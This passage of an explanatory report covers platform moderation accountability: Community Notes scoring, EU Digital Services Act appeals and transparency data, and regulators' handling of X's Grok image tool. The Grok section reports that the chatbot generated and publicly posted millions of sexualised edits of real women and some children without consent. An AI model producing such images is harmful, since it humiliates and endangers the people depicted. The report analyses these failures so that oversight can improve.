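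Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using the ratings they had received. The rule chose three quarters of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. If X published every note that passed either its own rule or this one, it would publish 39% more notes. To judge the quality of the additional notes, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These people found 85.8% of the additional notes helpful, compared with 86.5% of the notes that only X's rule chose and 90.8% of all the notes X published. The additional notes would therefore be slightly worse than the average published note.

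When both rules published the same note, the new rule published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The average gain was 9.3 hours, because some notes take a very long time to be published under X's rule. Nearly an hour matters when a post is spreading fast, but it is a small part of the 15 hours that ISD measured, since no scoring rule can publish a note before people have written and rated it.

Publishing on less evidence also means publishing more mistakes. Of the additional notes that the rule approved before their status locked, 34% no longer qualified when it locked. X could keep checking these notes until then, as it does with the notes it approves itself, which would leave 22,351 additional notes with a helpful share of 91%. The test could not measure how making the notes public would have changed people's ratings.

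If X used both rules, coordinated groups would find it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's simulations, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the published notes it targeted under X's current rule, and 5.6% with both rules. Five such accounts working together could get 17.7% of hidden notes published with both rules, up from 4.0% under the current rule. Twenty accounts could suppress more than 90% of their targets either way. The simulations leave out some of X's filters, so the real figures may be lower. Laprevotte also tested a stricter version in which a note must qualify even without its strongest supporting rating. Five accounts could then get only 11.9% of hidden notes published, but the number of additional notes also fell to 19,927 and the median gain in speed to about ten minutes.

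## Platform moderation in the European Union, recorded and appealed

X publishes the data behind Community Notes by choice, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in the European Union. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain the decision to the user, send a copy of the explanation to a public database, and hear any appeal. The user can also take the dispute to an outside body. Platforms make billions of these decisions a year, many without human review, so oversight depends on users who object and on records that outsiders can examine afterwards.

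As Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026), some duties apply to online platforms of every size, and national authorities enforce them. The strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, which at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission designates and supervises these services, which must also assess the risks they create for society. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine.

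### What happens after an automated removal

Suppose a woman in Belgium posts a video of a fight at a demonstration, and the platform's software removes it within seconds as graphic violence.

1. The platform sends her a statement of reasons. It gives the ground for the removal, which may be a law or the platform's own terms, discloses any use of automation, and tells her how to challenge the decision.
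2. The platform submits the statement, without personal data, to the Commission's public database "without undue delay".
3. She has six months to appeal to the platform.
4. She can ask a certified out-of-court body to review the decision, and she can always go to court.
5. The platform counts the removal in its next transparency report. A very large platform publishes two reports a year, and must state how accurate its automated moderation is in each official EU language.
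6. Approved researchers can ask a very large platform for internal data, which could include her video.

At a recent count, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, filed by 367 platforms. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions, roughly 1.6 billion, as fully automated. Spending one minute checking each of those would take more than 25,000 full-time reviewers six months.

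Much of this volume has little to do with public debate. The most frequently reported violations include unsafe products and missing consumer information, which mainly concern online shops. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

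### Appeals to the platform

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This is a considerable gain, because very few of those users would have gone to court over a deleted post.

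Appealing to the platform is a limited form of accountability, however, because the company that made the mistake also hears the appeal. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. An appeal therefore usually settles whether the platform followed its own rules, not whether those rules are fair. Appeals also take time, and if the woman's video returns a week later, most people who wanted to know what happened at the demonstration will have stopped looking.

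The number of people who complain depends partly on how hard a platform makes it to do so. In October 2025 the European Commission raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram handled reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation. Their owner, Meta, promised changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding and gave the company four months to introduce them, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks. It previously took between 11 and 20, The Brussels Times reports in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

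### Review by an outside body

Eleven certified bodies now hear disputes between users and platforms, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). They charge users nothing, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. According to the European Commission, both sides must engage in good faith, but the bodies cannot impose a settlement. Like Bovens's ombudsman, they rely on someone else to act on their findings. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

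Reviewers need to see what the platform removed, but often they cannot. When a user submits an eligible dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, the Centre asks the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour by default. The Centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, published in May 2026, records 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were defaults. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

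| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left online | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre could examine far more of the posts that were still online, because it can use a link from the user if the platform does not send the post. After a removal or suspension, it depends on the platform whose decision it is reviewing. In suspension cases, it asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied this in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some platforms said they could not find the post, although the user had provided all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary.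 Others sent only the text of the user's profile.

A default decision is a poor substitute for a review because it does not establish whether the suspension was justified. The account may also stay closed, since the decision is not binding. Defaults also distort the statistics. The Centre ruled against platforms in 88% of its decisions if defaults count as wins for the user, compared with 59% of those where it saw the evidence.

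The same problem affects User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) report that User Rights was missing information in 66% of its decisions on restricted content, and that nearly all of these favoured the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that users need such bodies, but these figures make the 84.4% result look weaker.

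Platforms also differ widely in how often they follow the decisions. By User Rights' count, TikTok ended up treating the content as recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 1,000 disputes brought by three groups that monitor hate speech, and knows of only a handful in which a platform acted on its decision. In March 2026 another organisation complained about a TikTok video that used an artificial voice and matching lip movements to make a newsreader appear to deliver a misleading report about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI content, but it was still online in mid-April. The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide, so even a cooperative platform would usually act too late to limit how many people saw such a video.

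Platforms also have complaints, mainly about money. Sullivan and colleagues are from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group that runs a working group of platforms on these disputes. They point out that the idea for the system came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. In the experiment, the outcome of the review was binding, and complainants paid a significant fee, refunded only if they won. The final Act made the outcome non-binding and the fee optional. Users can choose among the bodies, so those that charge a fee will lose cases to free ones. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity instead of quality.

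The partnership, whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, had already warned of abuse, uneven expertise and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The concern about fees is reasonable, since a body that platforms pay has a reason to attract disputes. But User Rights rejected as inadmissible 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. Fees also cannot explain why platforms so often fail to send the content.

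The European Commission is still deciding what to change. In November 2026 it published *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, produced by outside experts, which found that the system works but depends on better cooperation. The study lists five problem areas, including fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. On 4 December the Commission invited evidence for a wider evaluation of the Act, which will cover both kinds of appeal, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

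### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 30% and 52% figures are shares of the decisions that people chose to challenge, so they do not measure how often platforms are wrong overall. People who depend on an account for income have a strong reason to appeal, but those who know that their post broke the rules have little. Others do not know that they can appeal, or give up when they see the form.

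Two invented platforms show how much this matters. Each removes a million posts and, for simplicity, decides every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |

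Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as platform A, but an outsider who saw only the appeals could not tell them apart, because 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appealed on A and only 3% did on B. A reversal rate can also change when moderation does not, and would fall if a platform simplified its appeal form and attracted more hopeless appeals.

### Estimating errors with a random audit

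A random audit avoids this problem because chance determines which decisions the auditors examine. Suppose they carefully review 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find that 50 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

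That precision hardly depends on how many posts the platform removed, but estimates for small groups within the sample are less precise. If auditors divided the 1,000 removals equally among the EU's 24 official languages, each language would have about 42, and an estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. Auditors would also need a second sample, drawn from the posts still online, to estimate how many posts the platform should have removed but left up.

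Outsiders cannot carry out such an audit with the public database. The database may record, for example, that a platform removed a video for violence, but it contains neither the video nor any way to identify it. Platforms can audit themselves, and *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) reports that their published quality figures typically come from random samples. But the people who check the sample use the same rulebook and tools as the system they are checking. If both misinterpret a rule in the same way, the audit will count the mistakes as correct decisions.

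### A minimum error rate from successful appeals

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, proposed a different check in November 2026. Appeals can show only the minimum number of mistakes a platform makes. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong. If *D* is the number of automated removals, *R* the number it reversed on appeal and *F* the unknown number of wrong ones, then *F* is at least *R*, and the error rate *F*/*D* is at least *R*/*D*.

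The minimum holds no matter who appeals. If few people do, *R* will be far below *F* and the minimum will be uninformative but still true. The same applies when some appeals have not arrived yet, so a platform can run the check before the six months have passed.

A platform may restore a post without conceding that it made an error, either as a gesture of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence. If at most a share *ε* of reversals are of this kind, the error rate is at least (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D*. If that exceeds *b*, the highest error rate the platform has said it will accept, the platform has missed its target.

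In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. It has therefore conceded errors in 4.7% of its removals, against a limit of 3%. The reversals would fail to show that the platform exceeded the limit only if more than 36.2% of them were not real concessions, since the limit allows 30,000 errors, which is 63.8% of 47,000.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

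- Every reversal belongs to one of the *D* removals, and each removal counts only once. A platform that compares this month's reversals with this month's removals breaks this rule, because some of the reversals concern earlier decisions.
- The second reviewer has the same evidence as the first, and applies the same version of the rules equally strictly.
- Apart from the share *ε*, a reversal shows that the removal was inconsistent with the platform's rules. The method does not test whether the rules themselves are right.
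- The platform set *b* before it knew the results, and meant it as a limit for this particular group of decisions, not as a long-term aspiration.

The sampling assumption applies only when the method also uses an audit. When a target is missed, Agarwal and colleagues advise suspecting the first assumption before blaming the moderation, because appeal records often mix different kinds of cases.

Similar reasoning puts an upper limit on recall, the share of violations that a system catches. Suppose a platform correctly removes at most a million posts in one category, then removes another 140,000 that its system missed, after users report them. The system's recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, so a claim of 95% must be false. This limit holds only if the million includes correct removals by all of the platform's systems in that category.

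Agarwal and colleagues prove that a random audit is not a good substitute for a declared limit. Under such an audit, the platform would raise an alarm whenever the number of reversals exceeded the highest number of errors consistent with the audit. But as moderation got worse, a sound audit would find more errors, and the threshold would rise with them. The alarm would almost never go off, and if it did, the more likely cause would be a fault in the audit or the records.

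The check can reveal that a system is bad, but passing it does not show that the system is good. Successful appeals amount to 0.6% of removals on both of the invented platforms above, so Platform B would pass a test with a 3% limit even though its true error rate is 20%. A platform could also improve its result by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

A gap in the law may be the more serious obstacle. The Act obliges platforms to report how accurate their systems were but not to set a target in advance, so there is usually no *b* to test. It also does not define accuracy, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions that survived appeal, and then appeals could never show the reported figure to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms publish a target for each group of decisions. Because a company might choose a target too lenient to miss, they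 would require it to publish the one it uses internally. The method has not yet been tried on real data, but it would take little extra work because platforms already hold the numbers.

### When a platform's two sets of records disagree

Until recently, each platform chose its own format for transparency reports, which made them hard to compare. The Commission introduced a common template that applies to data from July 2025, and the first reports to use it appeared in early 2026. Software can read the new reports, and their categories match those in the database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), people can therefore look for mismatches between the reports and the database on a large scale.

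In May 2026 Trujillo and colleagues did so for the eight largest social media platforms and found problems at all eight. The table compares how many actions some of the platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms in the second half of 2025. The number for each platform should be about the same in both places.

| Platform | Actions in the public database | Actions in the platform's own report |
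|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The database contains fewer than one YouTube action for every hundred that YouTube says it took. It is also less current than it is meant to be under the Act. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days, compared with 17.6 days for TikTok.

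The entries on automation are also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as manual, even though they show that it acted on the day the content appeared. The database's overall figure of 43% therefore depends on how each platform fills in the form, and the true share could well be higher.

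A system can have high published accuracy and still miss most violations, so recall is the first figure to check for how much it misses. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, precision is the share of removals that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches. For users' content, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% and precision of 86.4%, but recall of only 0.15%. This is possible because most posts break no rule. If 10,000 of a million posts were violations and a system caught 15 of them, it would still be right about 99% of the time by leaving the other 990,000 posts alone. YouTube's recall for advertisements was 99.96%, so the low figure for users' content may reflect an unusual way of counting. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% and recall of 52%.

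Trujillo and colleagues caution that the mismatches could result from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law, and that the data cannot show which of the two records is more accurate. Comparing the records also cannot reveal actions that a platform left out of both.

Some of the platforms' explanations are plausible. Snapchat says it reported accuracy by country because it does not generally track the language of posts, while Google complains that the Commission has not explained precisely how to count active users. The Commission could resolve such cases with clearer definitions. Other problems, such as wrong country codes, need only an automatic check before publication. The template did make the disagreements much easier to find, but a regulator who suspects that a platform removes too much must first work out which of the platform's totals to believe.

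### Moderation around the 2024 European elections

An election is a good test of whether the database can be used to answer a question that matters to the public. Very large platforms said in their risk reports that they had taken special measures for the European Parliament elections of June 2024, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed for March to October 2024. They examined how many actions the platforms took each day and how long after a post's publication they acted on it.

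Neither changed meaningfully around the vote. A close look at eight of the sharpest spikes connected only one to the elections. That spike came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a large batch of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. The batch was identifiable because LinkedIn had used a specific category. For most of the other spikes, the descriptions were too vague to show whether the elections had played a part.

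Vague descriptions were common. On average, platforms assigned 41% of their statements to a catch-all category for content outside the scope of their service, barely less than the 43% in the database's first months. Some entries were impossible: TikTok reported in about 12,000 statements for 10 May that it had moderated content before anyone published it, although these were only about 0.1% of its entries for that day. X reported that people had made 99% of its decisions without any delay, mostly about synthetic media, which is difficult to detect by hand at scale.

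The lack of change may mean that platforms did little that was new, or that they acted in ways the database does not capture. For instance, a platform that limits political advertising in advance has less to remove later and so files fewer statements. Independent observers found that false stories about electoral fraud continued to spread, which makes the first explanation more plausible but does not rule out the second. If people cannot use the database to tell a platform that prepared well from one that did nothing, it gives them little help in holding either accountable.

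### Researchers' access to the underlying data

Someone outside the company would have to see the posts to find out which explanation is right. Article 40 of the Act allows this in principle. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers must belong to a recognised research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that their project concerns a risk to society in the EU. They must also say what data they need and how they will store it. For sensitive material, they may have to work in a secure environment.

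Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose using this access to check the database itself. A researcher would obtain the posts that a platform moderated in a given period, work out what each statement of reasons should have contained, and compare the result with what the platform filed. This would reveal missing and misleading entries, which comparing two self-reported totals cannot do. Because there are so many posts, they suggest that AI could classify them. AI would introduce its own errors, so people would still need to check a random sample.

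In mid-2025, researchers had difficulty getting access to platform data. Application forms were hard to find, the eligibility rules were too restrictive, and platforms' answers were often slow and vague. The Commission's proceedings against X included a complaint that the company had not given researchers proper access even to public data. To investigate how often a platform's suspensions are wrong, researchers may have to request data from the same platform that withholds a suspended user's post from a dispute body.

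## Grok's image edits and the regulators' response

Most decisions in the Digital Services Act (DSA) database concern material that users upload, but in the last days of 2025 a platform's own software produced harmful material. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owns X, and it has a public account on the platform. On 29 December, X offered users a Grok feature that altered photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many people used it to show women, and some children, in revealing clothes or sexual poses without their consent. A request of a few words was enough, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and Grok posted the result publicly.

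Anyone could see that Grok had made the images, and they could humiliate the people they showed even if no viewer was fooled, so labelling them as AI-made would not have solved the problem. Reviewers had to find out how many images there were, whether the people in them had consented, and who could stop Grok from producing more.

### How many images Grok made

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The average rose from about 24 images a minute to about 340. To have a person spend one minute reviewing each image before it appeared, X would have needed about 340 reviewers on duty at all times.

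The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified the sample with the help of AI and reviewed some images by hand, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million in 11 days, or 190 a minute.

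With a sample this large, chance alone would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children and scaled this up to 23,338. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling when interpreting its estimate of 3 million. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not test for consent, so the total could include images of adults who asked Grok to edit their own pictures. The estimate therefore does not show how many images were illegal or non-consensual.

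Other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to identify sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the nine days, or 41% of everything it posted. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2025) found that 53% of 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year showed people in minimal attire.

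The earliest figures were much lower. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. The surge was only beginning, and Copyleaks was estimating a narrower category of images than CCDH later did. Even so, an official who relied on that figure in the first days of January would have had little idea of the volume.

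All these counts cover only public posts, and nobody outside the company could count what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. X had also blocked outside research into sexualised images on the platform, Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X*, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

### Which restrictions worked

X first responded by threatening users. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* quotes a spokesperson saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The table lists the company's later steps alongside those of governments.

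| Date in 2026 | X | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | | India's IT ministry orders X to change Grok, including by restricting nude and sexualised images |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | Limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users (Newswav dates this to 9 January) | |
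| 9 January | Replies to Ofcom | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | Says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, and that Grok will not make such images where they are illegal | |
| 15 January | | Ofcom welcomes the change but continues its investigation |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
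| 3 February | | The UK's privacy regulator opens its own investigation into X and xAI |

The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January. All three Asian governments had restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

The paid-only limit was the first step that significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. It came on the ninth day of the surge, after Grok had posted millions of images. It could take effect quickly because X controlled the generator, so one software change applied to every later request. However, The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people who did not pay could still edit images.

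After the limits of 14 January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the ban on such edits by Grok's account applied everywhere, while the wider block on generating such images applied only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found, however, that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), a Reuters investigation found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said those people had not consented.

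Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had ordered these changes, but India's IT ministry had ordered X to restrict such images, and Malaysia's communications regulator had demanded effective safeguards in early January. This pressure probably contributed to the paid-only limit. Ofcom's deadline also fell a day after that limit, and Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes the later change of course to European regulators. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came too late to explain the first limit but may have hastened the second one. A national block keeps a country's residents from using the tool, but people abroad can still use it to alter photographs of those residents.

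An automatic stop could have acted sooner. One trigger could have been the number of images Grok was posting, which X could measure and which had risen fourteenfold. The journalists' method could provide a second trigger, because AI models that can sort half a million images after publication could also screen them beforehand. If the share of sexualised edits had crossed a preset limit, the software could have suspended editing until someone found out why. This would have blocked some harmless edits of holiday pictures, but that seems minor compared with the disruption stock exchanges accept when they halt trading.

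### Where the investigations stand

Neither the British nor the EU investigation had produced a decision by early December 2026. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. According to Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was then still gathering evidence and considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. If it finds such grounds, it will issue a provisional notice, and X will reply before Ofcom reaches a final decision. The News International described the narrowed case less cautiously, as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

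The investigation had some effect before any ruling. Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then set that part of the case aside to concentrate on illegal content.

British law also limits what Ofcom can investigate. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that someone makes alone with a chatbot, without a web search, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate illegal images that spread on X but not their creation in the standalone Grok service. Since 6 February, however, it has been a crime for a person in the UK to create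 such an image or ask for one.

Ofcom can ask a court to block a service, but the procedure is slow. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, says that a court-led process would not allow particularly speedy action even with the reforms Ofcom wants. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested that Parliament consider a new power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases. Such a power would suit an episode like this one, where most of the images counted appeared before the formal investigation began. It would need safeguards, because the regulator would use it before establishing the facts.

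The European Commission's case covers how X handles the risks from Grok and from X's recommendation systems. When the case opened, one official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission can accept commitments from X, or impose measures if X does not change enough. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) adds that the Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency breaches unrelated to Grok's images.

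### The duty to assess risks before launch

The central question in the EU case is what X did before it released the feature. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to do the following:

1. Identify and analyse the serious risks that their services create, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing.
2. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
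3. Repeat the assessment every year, and carry out an additional one before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

The last duty matters most here. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the Commission will examine whether X made such an assessment for Grok and sent the Commission the report before launch. Under British law, X has a similar duty to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service (Ofcom, 2026).

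Such an assessment is not rushed, as reviews in other cases have been, because a company can take as long as it likes before launch and does not need to read millions of posts. A tester could have given Grok a few dozen photographs of consenting colleagues, asked it to undress them, and recorded how often it complied. The test would not have predicted the size of the surge, but it would have shown that the feature could do what people later used it for.

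Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned or assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok whether it is part of X or a related system. Grok was already part of the platform, although an annual report could not have covered a feature that X had yet to design. One of the reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk.

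Vergnolle's finding points to a weakness in the duty. A company that assesses its own risks also decides what to assess, so an outsider who reads the report cannot easily tell whether the company judged a system harmless or never looked at it. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot leave out services they have built in. She also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could still have run the test with colleagues' photographs, but it would have had little chance of keeping up with 340 images a minute.

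The Commission has begun to penalise poor assessments. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes how the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. A company can therefore break the law by assessing the wrong thing, even if it files its report on time.

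### The findings on Meta's scam advertisements

On 3 December 2026, the Commission applied the same articles to Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-made or altered footage of public figures who appeared to have profited from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

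The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not analyse these tactics properly or do enough to counter them. Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports, and the risk stayed largely the same throughout. According to the Commission, Meta still failed to introduce measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically, and gave users inadequate tools to report them. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

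If both accounts are right, X left the risk out of its reports, while Meta reported it four times and did too little about it. Meta's failure is easier for a regulator to prove because its own reports show that it knew. The remedies also differ. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers, which it could do before accepting their money. Checking the identity of Grok's users would help the police find someone who had made an illegal image, but X could prevent the image by changing what Grok will make.

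The Meta case also shows how slow the process is. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028, though one case is a poor basis for a forecast and the Grok case is narrower. Even so, when companies obey the duty to assess risks, it prevents harm much faster than regulators can punish companies that disobey it.

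### Removal deadlines

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, if it was published without their consent. The law covers both real and AI-made images, and platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the removal process, so the duty did not yet apply during the surge in Grok's image edits.

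Since 20 February 2026, India has given platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government, down from 36. The limit for complaints about intimate or impersonating images fell from 24 hours to two. Ofcom says the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it.

In the earlier illustration, where half of a post's remaining views occur every five hours, 24% of the views have occurred after two hours, 34% after three and more than 99% after 48. The deadline also runs from the complaint or order, not from publication, so the person in the picture must first discover the image. A 48-hour limit therefore does little to reduce exposure before correction when a post spreads quickly. It can still matter a great deal to the victim, because an intimate image that stays online can resurface in a search years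 later.

Removing an image also does not stop Grok from generating more. After X deletes an edited photograph, another user can request a slightly different one, and the victim has to complain again. When Grok posts hundreds of images a minute, a removal deadline leaves much of the work to the people the images harm.

### Do short deadlines cause wrongful removals?

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the American deadline, arguing that platforms with little time to check a complaint would delete lawful material. Suppose a reviewer thinks a reported post is unlawful with probability *p*. If she leaves it up, the platform's expected loss is *p* × *F*, where *F* is the penalty for failing to remove an unlawful post. If she removes it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *L* is what the platform loses by deleting a lawful post. Removal therefore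 has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *L* / (*F* + *L*).

If the penalty for leaving up an unlawful post is 50 times the loss from removing a lawful one, the platform does best to remove anything with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. Among posts just above that threshold, about 98 of every 100 removals would be wrong. With more time, a reviewer could establish whether a doubtful complaint was true, but a short deadline makes her decide while she is still unsure. People who want to silence a critic could exploit this by filing false complaints. The US Act protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith but does not require them to offer the poster an appeal.

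Supporters can reply that intimate images are unusually easy to judge. A reviewer can see whether a picture shows nudity, and the person in it knows whether she consented, whereas nobody can settle in two days whether a political claim is false. They can also point out that leaving up an intimate image does more lasting harm than removing a lawful post, because a platform can restore the post but cannot make people forget the image. Wrongful removal does more harm when the post is news, since few people will read it a week later.

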